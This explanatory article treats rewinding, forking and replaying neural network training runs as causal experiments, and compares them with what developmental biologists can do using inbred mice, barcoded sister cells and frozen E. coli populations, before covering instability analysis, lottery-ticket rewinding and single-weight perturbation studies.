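# Rewinding, forking and replaying neural network training as causal experiments that developmental biology cannot run

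## What are rewinding, forking and replaying a training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets in small steps on a computer. At any step, the computer can save everything it is working with to disk. Rewinding restores the network to an earlier saved state. Replaying runs the same stretch of training again with nothing deliberately changed. Forking continues training from one saved state in two or more copies that differ in a chosen respect. Researchers can use these operations to test claims about how a network developed its properties. A zoologist cannot return a grown mouse to its tenth day of life and raise it again on a different diet, but researchers can do the equivalent with a network if they have the disk space and computing time.

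### Steps, runs, seeds and checkpoints

A training step begins with a batch, a small sample of the training data. For a language model, the batch is text, and the model must predict each word from the words before it. The training program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if any one weight moved slightly. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate scales the shift and usually follows a schedule that lowers it towards the end of training. A run is the whole sequence of steps, from random starting weights to the finished network.

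A training run starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and some methods also distort images at random or switch off random parts of the network. The program makes these choices using a formula that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and the same code therefore make the same random choices.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network part-way through training. Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that they can recover if a run fails. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, trace the practice to scientific computing, where it protected long simulations against machine failure, and call it the main safeguard in training large language models. The use of checkpoints in experiments was a by-product of this practice.

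### What a run needs in order to resume

A network's weights are enough to run it, but continuing its training as if it had never stopped requires more, mainly because of the optimiser. Language models commonly train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares for each weight. At each step, the optimiser moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. Each step therefore depends on earlier batches, and two networks with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the half-life of a gradient's influence on these averages as log 0.5 / log β, where β is the share of the old average kept at each step. This is about 7 steps when β is 0.9 and about 693 when β is 0.999.

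The full training state is everything the next step depends on:

- the weights;
- the optimiser's memory;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule;
- the place in the data, meaning which examples come next and in what order;
- the state of the random-number generators, which records how far along its series each one has got;
- any running statistics, such as the averages that batch normalisation (a common component that rescales signals inside a network) gathers during training and uses afterwards.

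Some training methods add other items to save, such as a second, slowly changing copy of the network that serves as a teacher. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant disease classifier trained in short rented sessions, also stores a fingerprint of the configuration to keep an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

A training run restored with its full state can closely match an uninterrupted one, while omitting part of that state can worsen the result. *SOLAR* (2026), a system that adjusts the learning rate while a language model trains, restores weights, optimiser, schedule, random-number state and data position whenever training goes wrong. In a test that forced the learning rate to eight times its proper value and then rolled the run back, the restored run followed the reference run to within 3×10⁻⁷ and drew the same data samples. In *When Is Availability-Aware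 Training Worth It?*, Mitra (2026) found that a small language model stopped and resumed many times with its full state reached a perplexity of 24.86 (a measure of prediction error, lower being better), exactly the same as one that never stopped. When each interruption wiped AdamW's averages, perplexity was 25.61. In Mitra's image-classification test, the program restored the optimiser but reshuffled the data after every pause, and accuracy ended at 87.3 per cent, against 88.1 for uninterrupted training. Mitra attributes the gap to the changed data order.

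These differences are modest enough for an ordinary user to ignore, but they matter to an experimenter looking for an effect of that size, at least if one branch lost its optimiser memory and the other kept it. The experimenter can avoid this problem by treating both branches alike. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), which studies the effects of rewriting a network's weights without changing its function, compares branches that reset AdamW's averages with a control that also resets them, and branches that keep the averages with a control that keeps them. Resetting both branches makes the comparison fair even when only the weights were saved, but the reset disturbs training, so the results describe a disturbed run rather than the original one.

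Often only a model's weights are available. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, the official guide for the PyTorch software, puts a resumable checkpoint at two to three times the size of the model. Sun and colleagues put it at seven times or more for large language models, because the copy used to run the model stores each weight in 16 bits, while training also needs 32-bit copies of the weights and both AdamW averages. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that these averages are missing from the public checkpoints of models such as Pythia, a family of open language models released for training research. Missing data can also prevent a replay. The checkpoint of *GeneSpeak-FP* (2026), a model that matches cell measurements to drugs and their targets, holds the optimiser, schedule and random-number states, but exact replay is still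 impossible because some data files are gone.

### The three operations

One line of notation covers all of this:

next state = T(state, data, noise)

Here the state is the full training state, the data is the next batch, and T is the training step with all its settings. The noise is everything random in the step. Most of it comes from random number generators. The checkpoint stores their state, so an experimenter can repeat or vary this part of the noise. A small remainder comes from hardware arithmetic, which does not always round results the same way.

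Rewinding a training run means replacing its current state with an earlier one. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that once the state includes every item that carries memory, the next update no longer depends on how the run got there. So if the restored state is complete, nothing in the network remains from the steps that originally followed it. The log still has to distinguish the continuations. In *AutoRL* (2026), a system in which AI agents supervise training, a resumed run inherits its checkpoint's step counter, so the same step number can occur in two different continuations. Each run therefore records its parent.

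Replaying means applying T again from the restored state with the same data and the same noise. (Machine-learning researchers also use "replay" to mean showing a network old data again.) Forking means applying T to two or more copies of the state with a chosen difference between them. The difference may be in the data, the noise, a setting of T such as the learning rate, or the state itself, as when the experimenter clears the optimiser's memory in one copy. Changing only the noise shows how much of the outcome still depended on chance. The run that supplied the saved state is the parent run, the continuations are its branches, and the branch with no deliberate change is the control branch.

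In an invented example, a language model trains for 1,000 steps, and the program saves the full training state as a checkpoint every 100 steps. A researcher tests each checkpoint on the same 100 questions about temperature conversion. The model gets 4 right at step 500 and 62 at step 600. Between those steps it trained on cookery pages that give oven temperatures in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the researcher suspects that these pages caused the improvement.

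The researcher rewinds the run to step 500 and continues it twice. The control branch reads the original batches. The altered branch reads the same batches in the same order, but with other pages of equal length in place of the cookery pages. At step 600 the control branch gets 60 questions right and the altered branch gets 21, so the cookery pages made a difference of 39 correct answers. The altered branch improved from 4 to 21 without them, so they explain only part of the control branch's improvement.

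The altered branch should be compared with the control branch's 60, not the parent's 62, because the control branch went through the same rewinding and restarting. Any cookery pages the model trained on before step 500 affected both branches, so the result concerns only the pages in that one window. The result may also depend on the horizon, which is the number of steps between the fork and the measurement. If the altered branch reaches 60 by step 700, removing the pages delayed the ability; if it is still at 21 at step 1,000, the pages were hard to replace.

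In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) use this design on real language models. They rewind to a saved checkpoint with its optimiser state, alter selected documents in the next stretch of data, and retrain with everything else in its original order. They also retrain several times on the unaltered data, because their repeated runs do not give identical results.

### Why a fork is a causal experiment

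Before the fork, the researcher in the example knew only that the model gained an ability during the same hundred steps in which it trained on some cookery pages. In those steps it also trained on thousands of other pages, the learning rate fell, and every weight changed. A series of checkpoints records which things happened together, while a fork changes one of them and leaves the rest alone. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843. He wrote that observation without experiment "cannot prove causation", and his "method of difference" compares two cases that share every circumstance except one.

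*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the modern definition of a causal effect, using a framework that Holland credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. A unit, such as a pupil, could receive either of two treatments, such as a new arithmetic course or the standard one. The pupil has two potential outcomes, the test score after the new course and the score after the standard course. The causal effect of the new course on that pupil is the first score minus the second. An effect is always relative to some alternative, so in the example above "the effect of the cookery pages" means their effect compared with the pages that replaced them.

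Nobody can observe both scores, because the pupil takes only one of the two courses. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. An ordinary training run has the same problem. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines a model's memorisation of a text as the causal effect of training on it. Once the model has trained on the text, the paper notes, nobody can observe how it would have performed without that training.

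Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical way is to assign many pupils to the courses at random and estimate the average effect, which may not describe any particular pupil well. The scientific way is to assume that two units are so alike that they would respond the same way to the same treatment. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully to make this assumption plausible, but Holland thinks they can never prove it.

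A fork takes the scientific way, and the assumption is unusually well justified here. The two branches are still separate units, so Holland's problem remains, but they start as copies that agree in every stored digit. The experimenter can also run the control branch twice to check whether copies treated alike stay alike. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, made this check at three checkpoints before measuring anything, and required the two control runs to agree bit for bit in weights, optimiser state and outputs. Equal accuracy would not have been enough, because two runs can drift apart and still have the same rounded score.

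The effect of a fork can now have an exact definition. For a chosen saved state, change, measure and horizon,

effect = measure(altered branch) − measure(control branch),

with both branches starting from the same saved state and both measured at the same horizon. Truong's experiment supplies a compact instance. The network is a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design behind current language models, and it learns to add numbers modulo 97. The change is a threefold increase, for 200 steps, in weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The measure is the logarithm of the loss on unseen sums, and the main horizon is 500 steps. Under any other horizon or measure the number could be different, and a report of "the effect" that omits them is incomplete.

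The design is now standard enough to have a name, the "forked-run experiment". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, calls it a basic way to analyse a training run.

### Why both branches should share their random numbers

If the altered branch happened to get a luckier data order than the control, the difference between the branches would reflect both the change and the luck. When both branches use the same random numbers, they share much of this luck, and the shared part cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

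Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain as a formula. For n pairs of runs,

variance(shared) = variance(independent) − (2/n) × covariance(altered outcome, control outcome).

The covariance measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. If both outcomes vary equally and their correlation is 0.9, sharing seeds cuts the variance of the estimated effect to a tenth of what it would be with independent seeds. Sharma's test case is a simulated economy in which a program learns to set taxes, with and without a basic income, over 22 shared seeds. The estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale. A paired analysis gave a 95 per cent interval of −0.052 to −0.027. An unpaired analysis gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and so leaves open whether there was any effect.

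Sharing helps only when the correlation is positive. It makes no difference at zero correlation and does harm at negative correlation. Forks should start out highly correlated, because their branches share a history as well as a seed, but the branches diverge as training continues. Truong found the response to the weight-decay pulse highly reproducible at 500 steps and less so at longer horizons.

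Sharing is also easy to break by accident. If an experimenter deletes a document from one branch's data and closes the gap, every later batch shifts and the two branches no longer see the same data in the same order. Replacing the document with one of equal length avoids this. If a single generator supplies all the random choices, one extra draw in one branch changes every choice after it. This is a good reason to follow Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's advice to use separate random streams for data order, image distortion and the network's own randomness.

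A single pair of branches still shows the effect under only one sequence of random numbers. Truong therefore ran three pairs from each checkpoint, using the same random numbers for both branches in a pair and new ones for each pair. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026), which uses forks to compare optimiser settings, reports that single forks once overstated an effect about fivefold. It uses them to find the direction of an effect, then confirms the effect with new runs from several seeds, since branches of one parent may not represent other runs.

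### What kinds of claim are at stake

A developmental claim is a claim about how or why a trained network acquired a property during training. Five kinds recur in the research, and they need different evidence. The table defines each kind using two properties, A and B, which may be behaviours or internal structures.

| Kind of claim | Can a series of checkpoints support it? | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
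| Order: A appeared before B | Yes, for that run and to the nearest checkpoint | Closer checkpoints, better measures |
| Data: this data produced A | No | Forks with and without the data |
| Timing: A had to come early | No | Forks that supply or withhold A's conditions at different steps |
| Formation: A brought about B | No, though it can count against the claim | Forks that block, delay or hasten the formation of A |
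| Generality: this holds for networks of this kind | Only for claims about order, with checkpoints from many runs | The same forks repeated in many runs |

Checkpoints show only roughly the order in which abilities appear. If they are saved every 100 steps, abilities that arrive at steps 610 and 690 both first appear in the checkpoint at step 700. The apparent order can also depend on the tests, because a more sensitive test detects an ability earlier. Within those limits, checkpoints can rule out some causes. If B was present before A formed, then A did not cause B to appear in that run.

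Researchers often disable a component of a trained model to see what it does. Barez and colleagues use the example of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. If disabling an induction head ruins a behaviour, the model needs that head at that checkpoint. But this doesn't show whether the behaviour developed because the head formed. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the head's formation during training.

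## Which of these experiments can biologists do?

To fork a developing system, an experimenter saves it, restores it, copies it, continues the copies under different conditions and reads their state without harming them. Biologists can do most of these five operations with something living. Fertility clinics save and restore embryos, microbiologists copy bacteria by the million, and researchers change a mouse's conditions by changing its diet. But nobody can do all five with one half-grown animal. Each of the usual substitutes lacks at least one operation, which limits what it can show about causes.

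### Animals that share a genome

The most familiar substitute for a copied animal is an inbred one. After about twenty generations of mating brothers with sisters, the mice of a strain are isogenic, meaning that their genomes are almost identical. A researcher can then treat one group and leave another alone. But two mice with the same genome can still be in different developmental states, because a young mouse's state also includes which cells it has and where they are, which genes each cell is using, how its neurons connect and what it has learned.

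These states can diverge even when animals live together. In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure. The mice, all female, lived there for three months with radio tags that tracked their movements (National Geographic, 2013). Their patterns of exploration grew more different with age. The mice that ranged more widely also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

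According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, differences in roaming among mice accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in new neurons, and it remains unclear how far the new neurons caused the mice to become different. In a neural network, researchers could test a suspected cause of this kind by forking the training run and blocking that cause in one branch.

Some differences probably start even earlier. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) reports that natural differences in mouse mothers' behaviour correlated with differences in their pups' behaviour and formation of new neurons, even though the animals had no genetic diversity. Two inbred mice are therefore more like two training runs with the same code and different seeds than like two branches of one run.

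Researchers deal with this by comparing groups, which is Holland's statistical approach. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 isogenic mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages. They measured the average and spread of each trait, and found that enrichment widened the spread for some traits. Neither measure shows how a particular mouse would have turned out in the other housing.

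Mammals can be copied more closely at the start of life. If an embryo splits in its first days, naturally or in a laboratory, both parts can grow into whole animals, so identical twins are in a sense a fork made close to step zero. This stops being possible before the embryo has formed any organs, so biologists cannot use it to answer most of the questions they would want to ask about development.

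### Frozen embryos and timed switches

Clinics and breeding laboratories routinely freeze mammalian embryos in their first week and thaw them months or years later. Freezing pauses an embryo but does not copy it. A frozen embryo yields at most one animal (or a set of twins), and thawing it uses up the saved state, whereas a checkpoint file can be loaded repeatedly. Some small animals survive freezing at a later stage, including young larvae of the laboratory worm *C. elegans*, but each larva can still develop only once.

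Other methods let a biologist change one thing at a chosen moment. Geneticists can breed mice in which a drug, given at any age they choose, switches off a particular gene in a particular tissue. Neuroscientists can put light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons, then use light to make those neurons fire or stop them from firing. These interventions are as precise as many of the changes researchers make to neural networks.

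Biologists usually compare a treated animal with an untreated littermate, which has its own history. An animal can serve as its own control if the effect passes quickly, because the researcher can switch neurons off, on and off again and see whether the behaviour follows. This doesn't work for effects on development, since an animal measured before and after a treatment is also older the second time. Experiments that deprived kittens of normal vision at different ages therefore had to compare different kittens.

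### Sister cells raised apart

Developmental biologists come closest to forking when they use cells instead of animals. When a cell divides, its daughters inherit the same DNA and begin with similar contents. Separating the daughters and raising them apart can show whether the parent cell was already committed to a fate. If sisters repeatedly become the same type of cell in different surroundings, they probably inherited a fate that was set before they were separated.

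Researchers use DNA barcodes to recognise related cells later. *Connecting past and present* (Chen, Liao and Peng, 2022) explains how a virus can insert a short random stretch of DNA into a cell's genome, and all the cell's descendants inherit this barcode. Ten random letters allow about a million different barcodes. If the barcode sits inside an active gene, a single sequencing run can identify a cell's family and show which genes the cell is using.

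Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, followed barcoded families of blood-forming cells. They sequenced some members of each family early and let others mature, in some cases in separate wells. Separated sisters tended to share a fate, and their fates matched more closely than the early measurements of gene activity could predict. The cells therefore seem to have inherited fate biases that the sequencing did not detect.

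In *Cell type determination for cardiac differentiation occurs soon after seeding*, Jiang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) got a different answer for human stem cells turning into heart cells. The standard protocol starts with genetically identical stem cells and produces a mixture of heart muscle, connective-tissue cells, epithelial cells and other types. The stem cells might already have differed in which types they were likely to become before the protocol began, or the differences might have arisen during it.

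The team infected several thousand stem cells with barcoded virus, using little enough virus that a marked cell would usually carry only one barcode. The cells grew for three days and doubled three or four times, so each marked cell became a family of roughly 8 to 16. The team then divided the cells evenly between two dishes and put both dishes through the recipe. On day 14 they sequenced individual cells and clustered them by gene activity.

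They calculated how each family's members were distributed across the clusters, then compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that are as different as possible. Relatives within a dish resembled each other. Of 49 families with at least 20 cells, 47 were more concentrated in particular clusters than random groups of the same size.

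Most of the resemblance disappeared when a family was split between two dishes. Eighteen families had at least five cells in each dish, and in 16 of them the two halves differed about as much as unrelated families did. Many cells die during the recipe, and the sets of families that survived in the two dishes overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

These results suggest that most cells took on their type after the split, but early enough to pass it on through several divisions. Consistent with this, cells of one type grew in patches, and 86 per cent of the heart-muscle cells the team imaged were in patches of more than 20. In network terms, the experiment is a fork in which only the noise changed, because both dishes got the same recipe but the cells' positions and neighbours differed.

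Disagreement between sisters is harder to interpret than agreement, because chance or surroundings may have decided their fates after the split, or the sisters may already have differed when the researcher separated them. Jiang and colleagues checked their method on melanoma cells treated with the cancer drug vemurafenib, which other experiments had shown to inherit their eventual state. Separated relatives were far more alike than cells from unrelated families, so the method can detect a fate set in advance. But the two exceptional families in the heart experiment were also much larger than the rest, and the team warns that small samples may have hidden weaker tendencies toward particular fates in the other families.

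Cell division copies DNA almost exactly but divides the rest of the cell's contents, such as proteins and RNA, partly by chance, so sister cells are only near copies. *Differentiation is accompanied by a progressive loss in transcriptional memory* (2024) describes sister cells that start with similar gene activity and become less alike as they specialise. Separating cells sooner helps. For *Lineage specification of human dendritic cell* (2017), researchers watched single blood progenitors under a microscope until each had four granddaughters, then moved these by hand into separate wells and grew them for two or three weeks. Even so, the granddaughters were already two divisions away from the original progenitor when they were separated.

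Researchers also cannot check how alike two sister cells were at the start, because reading a cell's gene activity normally means breaking the cell open. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding cell fate*, point out that this prevents them from measuring one cell repeatedly or profiling both a cell and its descendants. Instead, they destroy one sister to read its state, use that as the starting state of the other, and let the other develop. Truong, by contrast, could require two control runs of a network to match bit for bit and then continue the experiment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that new methods for sequencing living cells might remove the need to destroy the cells being measured.

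The same obstacle affects whole embryos. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* (2026) reconstructs about 75 per cent of the cell divisions in 16 mouse embryos and finds very similar family trees from one embryo to the next. The embryos span day 7.5 to day 10 at half-day intervals, but each provides only one time point, like a series of checkpoints taken from 16 different training runs. Because the embryos are so similar, the series can reasonably represent the typical course of development, but it cannot show what would have happened to any one embryo under other conditions.

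### Bacteria restarted from the freezer

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from some earlier point, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many small versions of this experiment, which Gould thought nobody could do. The best known come from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which has followed 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. All 12 descend from a single ancestor and live on a little glucose. Each day researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can restart evolution from the same sample many times.

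The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,000 generations. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the population's first restart, which was unplanned. In January 2003 the flask turned unusually cloudy, and the laboratory suspected contamination and discarded the population. In March it restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and this time the laboratory showed that the cause was bacteria growing on citrate. Weak citrate users had appeared before generation 31,500, earlier than the restart point, so this result does not show that the ability was bound to evolve.

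In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski ran the proper test of two explanations for why the ability to use citrate was so rare. It might have needed one extremely improbable mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time. In that case, restarts from early and late samples should be equally likely to produce citrate users. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated, in which case restarts from later samples should produce citrate users more often.

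Blount and colleagues took clones (bacteria descended from a single cell) from 16 points in the population's history and replayed evolution thousands of times. They report that the ability to use citrate evolved again only in restarts from generation 20,000 onwards. Blount reports no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 × 10¹² cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. About 11,000 generations before the ability appeared, the population had therefore changed in some way that made it more likely to evolve.

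The restarts showed roughly when the odds changed, but not which mutations changed them, so Blount sequenced the genomes of 29 clones. The ability itself came from a duplicated piece of DNA that put a normally silent gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that is active in oxygen. Later work that Blount and colleagues review suggests that some of the earlier mutations adapted the bacteria to acetate, a by-product of glucose. In bacteria with those mutations, weak citrate use became a slight advantage after long being a handicap.

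*Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) used restarts to test a suspected cause of an extinction in the same population. For more than 10,000 generations, the citrate users had shared their flask with a lineage that could not use citrate. That lineage died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. The researchers suspected that it died out because the citrate users had evolved into better competitors. If so, the mutations responsible should already have been common at generation 43,500, because useful mutations take hundreds of generations to spread in this experiment. The extinction should then happen again in restarts from that sample.

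They restarted 20 populations from generation 43,500 and another 20 from generation 40,000, where they expected few extinctions or none. Each ran for 500 generations, or about 75 days. The lineage survived in all 40. The 20 survivals from generation 43,500 are strong evidence that extinction was not nearly certain by then, but they don't rule out a modest risk. If each restart had a 14 per cent chance of extinction, the lineage would survive in all 20 about one time in twenty.

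This test could have missed a mutation that arose after the last sample, so Turner and colleagues also put the lost lineage back into later populations. The lineage could still establish itself, even in the population from generation 50,000. Bad luck in the daily transfer was also an implausible cause, because the flask had held more than ten million cells of the lineage before each transfer, and the chance of moving none of them was below 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. The researchers concluded that a rare accident, such as soap left in a flask, had probably killed the lineage.

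The frozen samples preserved the population's state from before the extinction but not the accident itself, whereas a full network checkpoint would let a researcher repeat an unlucky random draw. The bacteria's own state was also only partly preserved. Turner and colleagues regrew thawed bacteria for two days before their reintroduction tests, so mainly their genomes carried over, much as when a network is restored from its weights without the optimiser's state.

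Biologists can also use frozen bacteria to run forks with a control. For *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, researchers took three citrate-using clones from generation 33,000, made a genetically marked version of each, and founded 24 populations from these six clones. Twelve evolved for 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food, and 12 stayed on the original mixture of glucose and citrate. Two branches of a network can be trained with the same random events, but different mutations arise in every flask, so biologists need several populations per condition to average out the effects of chance.

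Another design reverses the fork by giving different starting states the same treatment. Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, let 16 populations of *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 generations, four in each of four environments, and then moved them to the same new environment for another 1,000. The populations' final growth rates depended on their first environment, but which genes mutated in the second period did not. The effect of history therefore depended on what was measured, as the effect of a fork does.

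All these experiments replay the evolution of a population, not the development of an organism. The populations changed over thousands of generations because mutations arose and some bacteria left more descendants than others. The experiments show that biologists can test claims about history by restarting it, but they leave open how a mouse's early experience shapes its brain.

### The five operations compared

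| Operation | Animals | Cell cultures | Frozen microbes | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Early embryos and a few small animals | Yes, by freezing | Yes, by freezing | Yes, if the program stores the full training state |
| Restore | Once for each frozen individual | Until the frozen stock runs out | Until the frozen stock runs out, or longer if regrown | Any number of times |
| Copy | Twins from a split early embryo; after that, only a shared genome | Sister cells, which are nearly alike | Samples of one population, or descendants of one cell, which are nearly alike | Exactly |
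| Continue under changed conditions | Yes, but each animal grows up once | Yes | Yes, with new mutations each time | Yes, with the same random numbers or new ones |
| Read the whole state without harm | No; scans and recordings show parts of it | No; sequencing usually destroys the cell | No, though researchers can sequence some cells and keep their relatives alive | Yes |

Biologists still cannot make an exact copy of an animal partway through development and raise the two differently. Even with the frozen bacteria, they cannot confirm that two living copies started out identical or make the same chance events happen in both.

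## When in training is the outcome settled?

To test whether the outcome of a training run is settled, a researcher can fork the run into two branches that differ only in their training noise. If the branches end up alike, the noise after the fork made no difference to the result; otherwise, the result was still open at the fork. Jiang and colleagues tested stem cells in this way by splitting each family between two dishes, but they could split a family only once. A researcher can fork a network from one checkpoint after another and look for the step from which the branches agree, which is when the outcome is settled.

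If a replay with nothing changed gives identical results, one clear disagreement between branches is enough to show that the outcome was still open when they split. Agreement is weaker evidence that it was settled, because a few branches can agree by chance. Similarly, 20 bacterial restarts without an extinction could not rule out a modest risk of extinction.

### Instability analysis

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a standard form of this experiment for networks that classify images. They call it instability analysis, and it goes as follows:

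1. Train a network from random weights to step k.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and its own random distortions of the images.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

They compare the networks by blending them. If W₁ and W₂ are the two networks' weights, then αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ gives the weights of a new network for any α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. Changing α from 0 to 1 moves the blend along a straight line from the second network to the first. The team measured the error E, the share of images a network misclassifies, at 30 evenly spaced points on this line. The loss barrier is then

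barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)],

where the maximum is over all values of α. It is the worst error on the line minus the average error of the two finished networks. (Other researchers put the loss in place of the error.)

Suppose two networks each misclassify 8 per cent of images that fall into ten equally common classes. If a network with the average of their weights misclassifies 90 per cent, it does no better than guessing, and the barrier is 82 percentage points. Each network's weights work well together, but not when mixed with the other's. If every blend also misclassifies about 8 per cent, the barrier is near zero and the networks lie in the same linearly connected region. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step k if the barrier, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders, was below 2 percentage points.

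When they forked before any training, the blends did no better than guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. The two branches started from identical weights, and different noise alone sent them to separate regions. Later forks gave lower barriers, and all the networks became stable well before the end of training. The table shows when four of them did. The first two were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the others on ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

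| Network | Stable from | Share of training completed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

For ResNet-20, training noise affected which region the run would end in only during the first 2,000 of 63,000 steps. At step 2,000, the network still made three times as many errors as it would at the end, and its weights were closer to their starting values than to their final ones.

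These times are approximate because they depend on the 2-point threshold, which steps the team tried, and the images used to measure error. When the team measured error on the training images instead of the test images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable from any fork they tried.

Branches from later forks might stay together only because they have less time to drift apart. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, restarting the learning-rate schedule at each fork and training both copies for as many steps as a complete run, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the network's state at step k, rather than the shorter training time, kept the branches together. They report this control only for the CIFAR-10 networks.

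### What pruned networks need from the early steps

Rewinding supplied separate evidence that the early steps matter. Engineers can often prune, or delete, 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but training such a sparse network from scratch usually works less well. Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains, from the start, a small subnetwork that could have trained alone to full accuracy. They looked for these subnetworks by training a network, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the rest to their starting values and training again. This worked for small networks but failed for larger ones.

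Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, rewound the weights left after pruning to their values at an early training step instead of resetting them to their starting values. When rewound to epoch 6 of 90, a ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its weights removed trained to full accuracy on ImageNet.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports that the change comes early in training. A ResNet-20 with about a sixth of its weights left, reset to their starting values, finished 3.2 points less accurate than the full network, no better than if weights had been deleted at random. When the remaining weights were instead rewound to their values at about step 500, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, the same kind of pruned network matched the full one. A VGG-16 with only 1.5 per cent of its weights left had to be rewound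 to about step 1,000 to match its full network.

A pruned network that starts from step 0 also goes through the first 500 steps, but without the weights that the researchers deleted. In the rewound version, the surviving weights trained alongside those weights for the first 500 steps. The full network must therefore do something in that period that the pruned network needs and cannot do by itself. This doesn't show that the researchers could have pruned the network at step 500, because the method uses the network at the end of training to choose which weights to delete.

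The pruned networks also became stable to noise at about the rewinding step from which they could reach full accuracy, and this held over a wide range of pruning levels. This correlation doesn't establish whether stability makes the accuracy possible or both depend on some other early change.

The changes in these steps seem not to depend on learning the right answers. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, found that they could approximate these changes by first training the network on blurred images, or on a task without human labels. The changes happened much faster with labels.

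### Changing a single weight

In instability analysis, the branches receive different batches at every step after the fork, so the experiment can't distinguish one decisive early difference from thousands of small ones that add up. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two with their spawn-and-perturb experiment. They trained a network to step t, copied it, and made a single small change to one copy's weights. Both copies then received the same batches, image distortions and deterministic arithmetic. The team confirmed that two unaltered copies ended exactly identical, so any difference between the branches came from the change in weights.

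For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a nudge one ten-thousandth the size of the starting weights was enough to produce a large barrier between the two copies when applied at the start of training. The team then nudged fewer and fewer weights, and changing just one of about a million still sent the copies to different regions. That change was much smaller than the rounding differences that hardware introduces into ordinary runs.

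The same nudges produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a nudge a tenth the size of the starting weights produced any barrier. In these results, no single step marks when the outcome is settled, because the size of disturbance that a network can absorb keeps growing. The 3 per cent that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20 is the point at which their network could absorb the continuing noise of ordinary training. Kwok and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each reduced the early sensitivity. Combining the two reduced it further but did not remove it.

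The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences typically grow exponentially. Here neither the distance between the two copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the cause of the divergence remains unexplained.

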